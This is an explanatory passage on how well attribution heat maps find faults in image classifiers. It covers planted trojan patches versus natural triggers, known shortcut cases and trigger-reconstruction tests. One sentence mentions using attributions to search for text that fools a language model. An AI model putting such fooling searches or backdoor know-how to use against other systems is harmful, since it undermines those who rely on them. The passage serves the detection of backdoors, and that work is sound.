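The network learned the natural triggers less reliably, although there were about twice as many examples of each. A patch looks nearly the same every time, while forks vary in shape, size and angle. Casper and colleagues also pasted the patches at random positions, so a patch's location was unrelated to its surroundings. A real fork usually comes with a plate and food, which the network could use as cues instead. They did not run the attribution methods on the natural triggers, so how much worse the methods would perform is unknown.

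### Problems that attributions helped to find

Despite these results, attributions have led people to real faults. The copyright mark on the horse photographs is a particularly clear case because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing the pictures. Bastings and colleagues mention that heat maps helped reveal that some medical classifiers relied on doctors' marks and tags. Adebayo and colleagues list other successes, including work on networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

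Casper and colleagues say that attributions had previously helped find faults only by guiding searches for text that fools a language model. They overlook the horse example, but such searches are a good use of attributions. A person changes some of the highest-scoring words and runs the model again. If the new text fools the model, the fault is real even if the attributions were unfaithful.

For the same reason, a method with many false alarms can still be useful. Testing a suspicious corner of an X-ray may take only a few minutes of editing, whereas a missed shortcut could harm patients. But the successes don't show how often attributions miss a fault, because researchers are more likely to publish a shortcut they found than a search that found nothing. Planted causes let researchers count misses, which they can't do when faults remain undiscovered.

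The successes may also involve unusually common causes. If a cause appears in a fraction p of the images and a developer looks at n random maps, the chance that at least one of those images contains the cause is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

About a fifth of the horse photographs had the copyright mark, so the chance that at least one of ten horse maps would include it is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If a patch were in one of every 3,000 images, the chance of finding it among 100 random maps would be only about 3%. Looking at a single class would improve the odds, but the developer would first have to pick the right one from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

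Attribution can't reveal a cause that appears in none of the available images. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that construct new images or patches to produce a given output. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. With the best single method, people chose correctly less than half the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing.
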